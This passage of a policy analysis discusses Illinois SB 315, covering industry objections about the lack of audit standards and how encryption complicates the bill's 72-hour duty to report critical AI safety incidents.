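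The answer may be hard to judge. The trade association NetChoice objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there are no recognised standards or certified auditors for such work, although companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. NetChoice represents the industry and wanted to stop the bill, but the shortage it describes would be worse for encrypted services, where there are only a handful of experiments to draw on.

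Encryption affects the law's duty to report incidents more than its audits. Under the Senate's text, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that can't read prompts may learn this late or never, and the 72 hours would not begin until it does. The duty also covers only extreme events, such as a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. Letters that defraud pensioners fall far below that threshold. The developer's framework has to explain how the developer identifies critical incidents, which gives an auditor grounds to criticise a service that has no way of noticing them.
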